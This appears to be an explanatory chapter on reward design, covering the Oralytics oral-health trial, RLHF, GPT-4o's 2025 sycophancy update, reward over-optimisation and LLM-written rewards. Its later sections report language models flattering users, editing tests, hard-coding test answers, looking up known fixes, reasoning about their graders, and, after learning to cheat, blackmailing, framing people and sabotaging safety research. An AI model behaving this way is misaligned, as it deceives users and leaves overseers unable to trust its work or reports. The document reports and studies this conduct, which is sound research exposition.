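Here I(…) is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. B̄ is the person's average brushing quality over the last 14 decisions, and Ā is the share of those decisions that led to a prompt. Both averages give recent decisions more weight, from 11% for the latest to 4% for the oldest. The first term penalises prompting somebody who already brushes well and has had prompts about half the time. The second penalises prompting anybody who has had prompts about 80% of the time. In 2022 the team planned to set ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100 and to review those values before the trial.

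Suppose a participant has a B̄ of 120 and an Ā of 0.6, and the algorithm expects a prompt to add six seconds:

| | Send a prompt | Send nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected brushing quality | 124 | 118 |
| Cost | 100 | 0 |
| Expected reward | 24 | 118 |

Sending the prompt scores 6 points higher than not sending it when the cost term is left out, but 94 points lower when it is included. For somebody with the same Ā but a B̄ of 50, the cost term is zero, so the prompt is still worth sending.

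The cost stands in for a calculation that the algorithm doesn't make. An algorithm that planned ahead would send a prompt only if

E(Q | send) − E(Q | send nothing) > V(send nothing) − V(send)

where V is the best total of later brushing quality that it could expect after each choice. The left-hand side is the immediate gain and the right-hand side the later loss. Oralytics replaces the later loss with 0, 100 or 200 points. Most of the proxy rewards in earlier sections differed from the true objective because somebody had left something out. Here the designers made the reward differ from their target on purpose, and they continued to judge the algorithm by brushing quality alone.

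### Tuning the cost without any prompts

Trella and colleagues built their simulator from an earlier study of 13 people. For each person, they fitted a model with two parts, one for whether the person brushes at all and one for how well. Nobody in the study had received prompts, and the team had no other data on how people respond to them. They therefore made up the effects of a prompt, drawing them at random from a range that excluded negative values.

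The simulator's model of burden was also an assumption. Whenever a simulated person met either of the conditions in the cost formula, prompts became 20%, 50% or 100% less effective for that person for at least a week, depending on the version of the simulator. The team tried a grid of values for ξ₁ and ξ₂ in each version, simulating 72 participants 100 times for every pair.

The values of 100 were a compromise. Brushing was worst in every version when there was no penalty, and the best penalties were larger when the burden was more severe. For the quarter of people who brushed worst, the best value of ξ₁ was zero, because they rarely brushed well enough for that term to matter.

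This test is partly circular. The simulated people grew tired of prompts under exactly the conditions the formula penalises, so a penalty was almost bound to help. The simulations show that the formula works if people behave as the designers expected, but they are not evidence that people behave that way.

Trella and colleagues report that Ā was about 45% or lower in three quarters of the trial data. If the thresholds stayed as planned, at least three quarters of decisions carried no cost. The algorithm may have learned to stay below the thresholds, or sending more prompts may have brought little extra reward even without the cost.

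### A bandit with one model for everybody

Oralytics uses a *contextual bandit*, one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. It learns which action brings the most immediate reward in each state and ignores how the action changes later states. A full Markov decision process would also require estimates of transition probabilities, and the team doubted that 140 noisy decisions per person were enough data to estimate them. A bandit was also less likely to crash or miss its morning deadline.

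The algorithm estimates the *advantage* of a prompt, meaning the expected reward for sending it minus the expected reward for sending nothing:

advantage = β₀ + β₁ × time of day + β₂ × recent brushing + β₃ × recent prompts + β₄ × app opened

The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the β values. In standard *Thompson sampling*, it chooses each action with the probability that the action is the best one. If the estimated advantage of sending a prompt is 5 points with a standard deviation of 10, the advantage has about a 69% chance of being positive, so the algorithm sends a prompt about 69% of the time. Oralytics used a smoothed version and kept every probability away from 0 and 1.

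Such a simple formula can't reproduce the sudden jumps in the penalty. The algorithm can only learn that prompts become steadily less worthwhile as recent prompts or recent brushing increase, so it also applies some of the penalty in states where the designers set it to zero.

The algorithm estimated a single set of β values from all participants' data and used it for everyone, which the team calls *full pooling*. Somebody who joined in the trial's third month benefited from what the algorithm had learned from earlier participants. The drawback is that the algorithm treats two people in the same state alike. If prompts add 20 seconds for one of them and nothing for the other, the pooled estimate is 10 seconds for both, and more data from the same two people would not correct it.

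After the trial, Trella and colleagues fitted a simulator to each of the 72 participants and compared one model pooled across everyone with a separate model for each person. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without. At the 25th percentile of participants, it was 43.0 seconds either way. The researchers conclude that pooling was worthwhile. The average gain of 0.3 seconds is very small, but the result suggests that pooling did no harm in a trial of this length.

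### Registering an algorithm that keeps changing

The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the work, requires researchers to register clinical trials publicly. The 2022 entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, describes a single group of participants who are randomised twice a day to receive a prompt or no prompt. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call design decisions a "one-way door" because, if a team alters the treatment midway, other scientists can't tell what the team tested or repeat the trial.

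The policy changes every Sunday, which seems to conflict with this rule, so the team set a fixed procedure for producing it, including the reward, the learning method and the weekly timetable. The FDA's pre-authorised plans for later changes to medical devices follow similar reasoning. The system also saved every state, action, probability, random seed and code version so that somebody could later reconstruct its decisions.

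The limits on probabilities served the same scientific purpose. Because every prompt depended on a random draw with a known probability, researchers can compare prompts with no prompts without the hidden confounding found in hospital records. The drawback was that participants sometimes received prompts that the algorithm predicted would be useless.

The team also had to decide in advance what would happen when the software broke, since improvising a repair could change the registered treatment. It prepared three *fallback procedures*:

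1. Each morning, the system drew up a schedule of prompts for the rest of a participant's time in the trial, and the app stored it. If the app could not get a new schedule, it used the old one.
2. If the system could not draw up a schedule, it chose each prompt with a probability of 50%.
3. If data were missing or garbled, the system stored them but left them out of the weekly update.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system filled in missing information when it made a stored schedule of prompts. For the first day, it used the participant's current state. For the next two weeks, it reused the latest brushing average and assumed the participant had not opened the app, because opening it would have fetched a new schedule. After that, each prompt had a 50% probability of being sent.

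### Faults during the trial

The system emailed the engineers when it detected a fault, and staff checked a dashboard every day. In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) sort problems by severity. Red problems, such as sending far too many prompts, harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data. Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green ones only need documenting for later analysis.

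Between 30 October 2023 and 21 February 2024, the fallback procedures dealt with seven incidents:

| Fault | Incidents | Days | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server was down | 2 | 4 | 23 in one, 24 in the other | Stored schedule |
| The algorithm could not read its database | 3 | 3 | 1, 1 and 5 | 50% probability |
| Data on app use did not arrive | 2 | 8 | 1 in each | Left out of the update |

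At least one attempt to get app data failed because the algorithm's requests exceeded a per-minute limit as more people joined, and the reply came back empty. The engineers then made the requests more efficient.

Early in the trial, the program that passed schedules to the phones sent some participants blank ones because it did not wait long enough to collect them all. This fault did not trigger the fallbacks either, because the algorithm itself was working correctly. Staff noticed on the dashboard that very few people had prompts scheduled, and engineers fixed the problem on the next business day. The team classed the fault as green because it lay outside the algorithm, but it looks more like a red one for the participants, who got no prompts.

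Trella and colleagues report no red problems caused by the algorithm. However, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) excluded ten participants from its analysis because synchronisation faults led to messages outside the 70-day period.

A second trial in the monitoring paper tested MiWaves, an app to reduce cannabis use, and enrolled 122 young adults in 2024. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list of participants didn't change, so one person received the decision meant for another. Engineers fixed this within a day.

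### Whether the algorithm learned anything

During the trial, the estimated advantage of a prompt rose in some states and fell in others. Random choices can produce such trends by accident, so Trella and colleagues used a *resampling analysis*. They picked 16 states. For each one, they ran the trial again 500 times in a simulator where a prompt made no difference in that state, and checked whether the real estimates had moved further than the simulated ones. They highlight three:

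| Time | Recent brushing quality | Recent prompts | App opened the day before | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | A prompt helps | Probably real |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | A prompt doesn't help | Probably real |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | A prompt helps | Probably chance |

The estimate for the third state rose over the trial in a way that looked like learning. Without the resampling, the team might have reported it as a success.

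The findings are plausible, since people who brush badly and get few prompts have the most to gain. But the simulator was built on data from the same 72 people. The advantage is also measured in reward after subtracting the penalty for prompting, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt worsened brushing. The analysis can't show that Oralytics improved anybody's brushing over the ten weeks, because the trial had no comparison group without the app.

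### Prompts that arrived after brushing

The algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, but not when. Before the trial, participants gave their usual brushing times, and the system relied on those times throughout. Gullapalli and colleagues analysed 9,660 half-days from 69 participants. The system sent prompts in 34.3% of them. In 1,808 half-days there was both a prompt and some brushing, and in 47.6% of those the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. (The trial papers say that prompts went out up to an hour before the stated time, whereas Gullapalli and colleagues say they went out at that time.)

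Late prompts probably also made learning harder. The design papers suggest that the algorithm credited each decision with the brushing in that half-day, even if the brushing came before the prompt. If so, a prompt that adds 20 seconds when it arrives in time would appear to add only about 10 on average. Changing the reward formula could not have fixed this. The policy also could not respond to brushing on the same day, because the toothbrush data reached the system only once a night.

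Gazi, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *SigmaScheduling*, propose to schedule each prompt at

t = t̂ + cσ

where t̂ is the predicted brushing time, σ the uncertainty of the prediction and c a negative number. With c at −1.5 and a predicted time of 8 a.m., somebody whose brushing time typically varies by 20 minutes gets the prompt at 7:30. Somebody whose time varies by two hours gets it at 5 a.m., which shows the drawback: the prompt is in time, but the person may have forgotten it by breakfast.

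They tested the method on the trial's records, aiming to send a prompt before at least 80% of each person's brushings. With an average wait of about 4.5 hours between prompt and brushing, a fixed lead time met this target for about 85% of participants and the new method for about 95%. When the target was two thirds, a fixed lead time did about as well as the new method, because most people's routines were fairly regular.

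### The second trial

The team expected to start a second phase in spring 2025. Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, last updated in December 2025, gives a start date of January 2026 and a completion date of September 2027. Gullapalli and colleagues confirm that the trial was under way by July 2026, using a method that keeps adjusting the timing of prompts to each person's habits. Their early results suggest that prompts now come at better times. There are no results yet on whether people brush better.

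ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* describes a plan to enrol 230 adults from three Californian dental providers and randomly assign half to the coaching app. The other half get the same toothbrush and ordinary instructions. After a two-week introduction, the trial lasts 19 weeks, nearly twice as long as the first trial, which gives annoyance more time to build up. The main outcome is how closely participants follow the recommended brushing frequency and duration.

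This comparison can show whether the whole package works, including its feedback, teaching materials and small rewards. Isolating the contribution of reinforcement learning would require a third group whose app sent the same kinds of prompts on a fixed or random schedule.

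## Language models trained on user approval and on tests

Companies that train language models by reinforcement learning mainly get rewards from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and from automatic checks such as software tests. They need these sources because no sensor can measure whether a paragraph is helpful, whereas the toothbrush in the Oralytics trial measured roughly what the researchers cared about.

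For a language model, the state is the text so far. The action is the next piece of text, about a word long, and the policy gives a probability to every possible next piece. The reward usually comes once, when the answer or the task is finished. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model has gone through *pre-training*, in which it learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and has usually been trained to imitate examples of good answers.

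### What the two rewards measure

To build the first kind of reward, people compare pairs of answers to the same request. A *reward model* r then learns to give the preferred answer a higher number, usually through the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A lead of one point means about 73% of comparisons should favour A, and a lead of three points means about 95% should. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that r scores highly. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

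The reward model learns which answers people chose after reading them, so it does not account for errors they missed or anything that happened to them later. In an early experiment, a robot hand trained on human judgements learned to hover in front of a ball so that it appeared to grasp the ball.

Automatic checks avoid this weakness because nobody has to be persuaded. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual setup for programming. The model receives an old copy of a real software project and a description of a bug, then edits the code. A program runs hidden tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, and the model earns the reward if its code passes them.

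Such tests don't measure whether the code is readable, whether it handles other inputs, or anything else nobody thought to test. They also don't measure how the model got its answer, so a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected results scores the same as one that does the calculation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

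OpenAI combines several reward signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to its published rules of behaviour and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed the use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

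Some invented scores show how an extra signal can do this. Somebody asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has weight w and the ratings have weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores higher when

8w + 5(1 − w) > 6w + 9(1 − w)

which requires w to be above two thirds. At 80% the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 60% it loses by 6.8 to 7.2, although the primary signal still ranks the two answers correctly.

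In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up on business advice shows how the user felt on reading it, not whether the business survived. The Oralytics team faced a similar gap between immediate and later effects, and subtracted from the reward an estimate of the harm from sending too many prompts.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it:

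| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off |

The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it scored the model partly on the same kind of feedback that had just become a reward. This was like testing the energy-only thermostat by reading the electricity meter. No evaluation in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI gave good metrics more weight than a few testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

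By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a poor personality, even if they are hard to quantify and user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for flattery to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try new versions early. It had also noticed a distribution shift. People were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year before, and flattery matters more in that kind of advice than in a recipe.

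OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed, so the thumbs signal is the likeliest cause rather than a proven one.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts how OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model also happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The language model learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of its answers to train later models, and the habit grew. Some accidental preferences in reward models are harder to spot than this one.

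### The rise and fall of true quality

A learned reward usually works at first. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as training continues. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

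They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL = E[ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ]

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one, and y is an answer that π gives to the request x. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as π produces answers that π₀ would rarely give. With d for the square root of KL, and the starting model's quality set to zero, true quality under reinforcement learning followed

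quality = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The slope of this curve is a − b − b log d, so quality peaks when

log d = a/b − 1

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, quality peaks at 1.36 when d = e, or about 2.7. It returns to its starting value of zero when log d = a/b, at d ≈ 7.4, while the proxy score is still rising.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a. The second column of figures shows what a modest reduction would do:

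| Distance d | Quality with b = 0.5 | Quality with b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 4.5 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 7.4 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 12.2 | −3.05 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. These answers are unseen states for the reward model, and optimisation steers the language model towards them. For example, if longer answers were better in all the training comparisons, the reward model will keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy don't explain the fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would still mean higher true quality on average, only by less than the score suggested.

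This curve gives designers an estimate of how far training can safely go, which is more useful to them than the theorem that almost any proxy is hackable. But the numbers are dated, because they come from models of the GPT-3 generation, and the researchers warned that the pattern might break down once models could deliberately manipulate a reward. The gold model also can't show the errors people make when judging answers, which were probably the problem with GPT-4o.

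Two of Gao and colleagues' findings differ from results in earlier sections. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, whereas Pan and colleagues' larger traffic networks often did. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues suspected this depended on their settings.

### Later work on over-optimisation

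The rise and fall has since appeared with other methods. Some companies train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the 2022 formula also fits this approach. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) covers rewards based on a *rubric*, a list of criteria for marking answers. In its medical example, the score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of 600 and then declined, while the training score climbed to 72%.

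Accuracy can peak very early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained for legal reasoning fell from 50% accuracy at step 15 to 33% at step 45, on 84 test questions, while its proxy reward rose. After the full 476 steps, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

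But an imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the answer with the highest score does no harm. Harm depends on whether the errors favour the kind of answer that optimisation finds.

One remedy is to collect new comparisons during training and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, would add b × d × log k to the final quality. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 7.4, two rounds would give a final quality of about 2.6 instead of zero. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that retraining slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round.

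The safe distance also depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, moving further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Extra data helps slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

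Their experiments again used a large reward model in place of people, and this formula fitted the results very well. For the smallest proxies, plain log M fitted almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the diminishing returns.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Tests are fixed programs, so they don't drift in this way. A model can still pass them without doing what the user asked, and researchers have looked for ways to measure how often this happens.

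In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. One version changed a single expected result, for example requiring a function to return 3 when the instructions implied 2. The models were told to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were wrong, so any pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of such tasks in large software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on short programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that treated the tested input as a special case.

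The set-up made a large difference. These figures are for tasks with two contradictory tests:

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, short puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, short puzzles | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person, large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
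| An option to stop and ask for a person, large projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them was a compromise, though it did not prevent them from writing special cases to pass particular tests.

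Warnings have been less reliable in other evaluations. In a 2025 evaluation by the research group METR, which Rogero summarises, a model hacked the reward in 80% of attempts. The rate fell to 70% when the instructions included "please do not reward hack", but rose to 95% when they asked for methods the designer had intended. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test data that overlapped with the training data. Judges classified 57% of the solutions as reward hacking, with rates from 21% for Kimi K2.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. A warning in the instructions did not reliably reduce reward hacking. The strict instructions in *ImpossibleBench* may have worked better because they also told the model what to do if it could not succeed honestly.

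*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set models 30 larger tasks, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The models could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests but scored lower on the hidden ones. The largest gaps between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One model, asked to write a compiler, produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

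Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, which seems too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that code can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones because of ordinary bugs, so this pattern alone doesn't establish hacking. But whatever its cause, the gap matters to anyone who uses the visible tests as a reward.

Another shortcut is to look up the answer. Training tasks often come from bugs that somebody fixed years ago, and the fix may still be online or in the project's stored history. Rogero cites a review by Cursor, the company behind the code-completion tool in the first section, which examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. An automated auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known fix in 63% of the successful attempts. When Cursor used a stricter set-up, the model's score fell from 91% to 82%, so it could apparently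 repair most of the bugs without looking up the fix.

Gui gave models 20 hard tasks without internet access, in projects stripped of every trace of the later fix. Nearly all the models searched for the fix anyway. They usually began honestly and started searching after they got stuck. Gui argues that they learned this in training environments that leaked answers, but the study did not compare models with and without such training. Its count may also be too high because it includes searches of installed packages. One task was to repair a package's dependencies, and an honest engineer might well search installed packages to do that.

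There is other evidence that training plays a part. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate of such exploits. It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that newer models generally did, except in the GPT series, while Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models.

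Cheating on this scale makes it hard to say what a model can do. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time the task would take a human. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, eWeek (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

Developers can clean up the training tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes removing leaked fixes and then using a separate "hack agent" to look for any that remained. The developers repaired what it found and repeated the process until it could no longer succeed. This covers only the exploits that the hack agent can find, and a more capable model may find others.

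### When cheating on code spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that learning to cheat on programming tests can affect a language model's behaviour well beyond programming. They told models about loopholes in some of Anthropic's own coding tasks, either in the instructions or through extra training documents. They then trained the models on those tasks by reinforcement learning and tested them in unrelated situations.

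The models that had learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged research on AI safety. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow bad habit leads to bad behaviour in general. Rogero notes that later training on human preferences removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that only cheating could earn the reward, and the instructions described the loopholes. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

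The researchers then staged situations in which a model could, for instance, blackmail somebody to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. They averaged the results into a score from 0 (no misaligned behaviour) to 1. The five training runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs on the same tasks with the loopholes closed scored lower.

Another change to the training, *inoculation prompting*, helped about as much. It uses training instructions that describe cheating as acceptable. One version reads: "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The models still learned to cheat, but in the staged situations they behaved much like models that had not learned to. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same, and inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the remedies they tried.

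The likely explanation is that the model's pre-training text associates cheating with bad character, so training a model to cheat against the designer's wishes also strengthens the other traits of that character. Cheating that the instructions allow counts as obedience, so it doesn't carry the same association.

Jose and Stastny tried to change the association itself. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views shifted the model's views as intended, but in that case there was no existing association to overcome.

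Inoculation prompting is not a proven remedy either. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom found some of the same spread but no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem until a particular context triggers it. Closing the loopholes is safer where possible, because the model then doesn't learn a bad habit that could spread.

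### What pre-training does for unseen states

The policies in earlier sections had little prior knowledge to help them in unseen states. For example, a drone policy trained for one set of propellers crashed with another. A language model is trained on text about a huge range of situations before reinforcement learning begins, so it can usually respond sensibly to a request that its reward never covered. People can also influence it with plain-language instructions, whereas the CoinRun policy could not be told to look for the coin. Strict instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% without retraining.

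The same breadth makes some failures harder to anticipate. A policy that crashes in an unfamiliar state is easy to catch, but a language model may stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Whenever the grader is right, doing the task and satisfying the grader earn the same reward, so training alone can't separate them. OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for behaviour that depends on what the model predicts its grader will reward, and reports that several frontier models reason explicitly about their graders during training. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, their most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked.

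How a habit spreads also depends on associations in the pre-training text that nobody has listed. In Jose and Stastny's work, the model passed every test of whether it had accepted the documents' message, but the documents still made its later behaviour worse. An engineer can compare a new drone's mass and motors with the range used in training, but has no similar way to compare a new conversation with all the text a language model was trained on.

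Pre-training seems to make models less likely to act incompetently in new situations, but it also seems to make it harder to predict when they will competently pursue the wrong goal. Tests in familiar settings can then make a model look safer than it is, as the casual chats did in the Anthropic study. After misconduct by its models in cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, much like the tests in *ImpossibleBench*.

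## Reward functions written by language models

Language models can also write reward functions for training other systems, so far mostly simulated robots. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) proposed using GPT-4 to write them. They cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

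### The reward design problem

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto described the *reward design problem* around 2010, and most work in this field still uses some version of it. It has four parts:

- a set of environments, each with states, actions and transition probabilities but no reward
- a set of candidate reward functions
- a learning algorithm L, which produces a policy L(E, R) from an environment E and a reward R
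- a fitness score F, which gives a number to any finished policy

The task is to find the candidate R that maximises

F(L(E, R))

F can be as simple as the share of attempts in which a robot opens a pair of scissors. But an untrained robot hand almost never opens scissors by luck, so if it is trained directly on F, nearly every attempt scores zero and the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. In practice, R therefore consists largely of rewards for intermediate steps towards F. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 12 simulated tabletop tasks, policies trained on success alone succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 74% for policies trained on the benchmark's hand-written rewards.

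Someone still has to supply F, and F can be a proxy too. If F for a self-driving car is the share of trips it completes, a trip that ends in a crash counts the same as one that never starts, and searching through more reward functions would not correct that.

### How Eureka works

Eureka searches for a reward in five steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the states and actions. It writes 16 reward functions in Python.
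2. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each function that runs without errors.
3. F scores the policies. A program also records the value of each reward component at intervals during training.
4. GPT-4 receives the best function and these figures, and writes 16 revised versions.
5. After five rounds, the search returns the function with the highest fitness.

Ma and colleagues repeated the search five times, for a total of 400 training runs per task. Writing 16 drafts at once protects against faulty code. If half of all drafts crash, the chance that all 16 do is 0.5¹⁶, or about one in 65,000. The recorded components help GPT-4 identify which part of a reward to change. When it received only the fitness score, average performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

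The paper prints one revision, for a robot hand that turns an object. An early version added the distance d between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which pays the hand for staying away. The revision used e^(−10d) instead, which is highest on contact. It also added a penalty for spinning the object at a speed v above 0.5, in proportion to

e^(−5(v − 0.5))

This penalty is largest just above the limit and is almost zero by v = 1.5, so it hardly discourages fast spinning. Anyone who reads the code can find the mistake without training a policy.

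All of Eureka's results come from simulators. Its rewards beat the human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot. A simulated hand also practised turning a pen to random positions and then learned to spin it.

The comparison with human designers is hard to interpret because each side had an advantage. The training settings had been chosen to suit the human designers' rewards, but Eureka used F to select its rewards from hundreds of candidates, and F was also the measure of success. The results show that the search finds rewards that raise F, without establishing that the resulting behaviour is what people want.

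Ma and colleagues accept that the fitness function F may not match human intent, and that it may not exist for many open-ended tasks. In one experiment, they replaced the automatically generated figures with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The new policy ran a little slower, but a large majority of 20 users preferred its safer, steadier gait.

### Judging behaviour against an instruction

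Lee and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between success and intent. Their task required a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. The policy trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target. The throw counted as success, and Eureka's numerical feedback did not distinguish throwing from pushing.

Their Reward Design Agent adds a written instruction I to the formal problem and replaces F(π) with S(π, I), a score for how well the behaviour of policy π matches the instruction. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks, examines videos of each trained policy, and gives every subtask a score from 0 to 1 with an explanation. In one round, the humanoid pushed the package by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 reported weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for forward movement by

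min(c₁, c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ measure the contact of each hand. Pushing with one hand, or with the torso alone, then earned nothing for forward movement.

| Simulated tasks | Source of the reward | Match with instruction (0 to 1) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | People | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
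| 4 humanoid tasks | People | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |

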